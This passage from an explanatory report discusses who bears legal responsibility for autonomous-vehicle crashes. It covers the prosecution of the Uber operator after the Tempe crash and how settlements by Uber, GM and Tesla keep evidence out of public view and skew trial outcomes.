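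Polk did not explain her decision in detail. A likely reason is that a case against Uber would have rested on choices that many employees made over months, such as removing the second operator, and prosecutors would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that those choices amounted to a crime. The case against the operator was simpler, because a camera had recorded her looking away. Polk also made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture.

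The outcome is poor evidence of how responsibility was divided, because the plea settled only what the operator had done, and no jury weighed her lapse against the company's decisions.

### What settlements keep from view

Elaine Herzberg's relatives settled with Uber on undisclosed terms less than two weeks after her death. General Motors also settled with a motorcyclist who collided with one of its self-driving test cars in San Francisco in 2017, although police blamed only him in their report. Fortune (2025) notes that suits against Tesla over crashes are often dismissed or settled and rarely reach a jury. Tesla settled with Walter Huang's family in April 2024, just before the trial over his fatal crash in Mountain View.

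Before a trial, each side must give the other relevant logs, emails and test results, often under a court order to keep them confidential. Much of this becomes public only if a lawyer uses it in open court or a judge discusses it in a ruling. A settlement can end the case before either happens. The public still learned a great deal about the Tempe crash because the NTSB investigated it. The NTSB did not investigate the Key Largo crash, and without the lawsuit few people outside Tesla would know about McGee's 23 lockouts.

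Settlements also make verdicts a biased sample. Companies have the most reason to settle cases they expect to lose, and injured people may drop cases they cannot afford to prove, so the share of trials that Tesla wins does not show how often its design contributed to a crash. Families have good reasons to settle too. Benavides Leon's family had been in court for more than five years when the outside groups filed their briefs in July 2026, and Tesla was still contesting the award.
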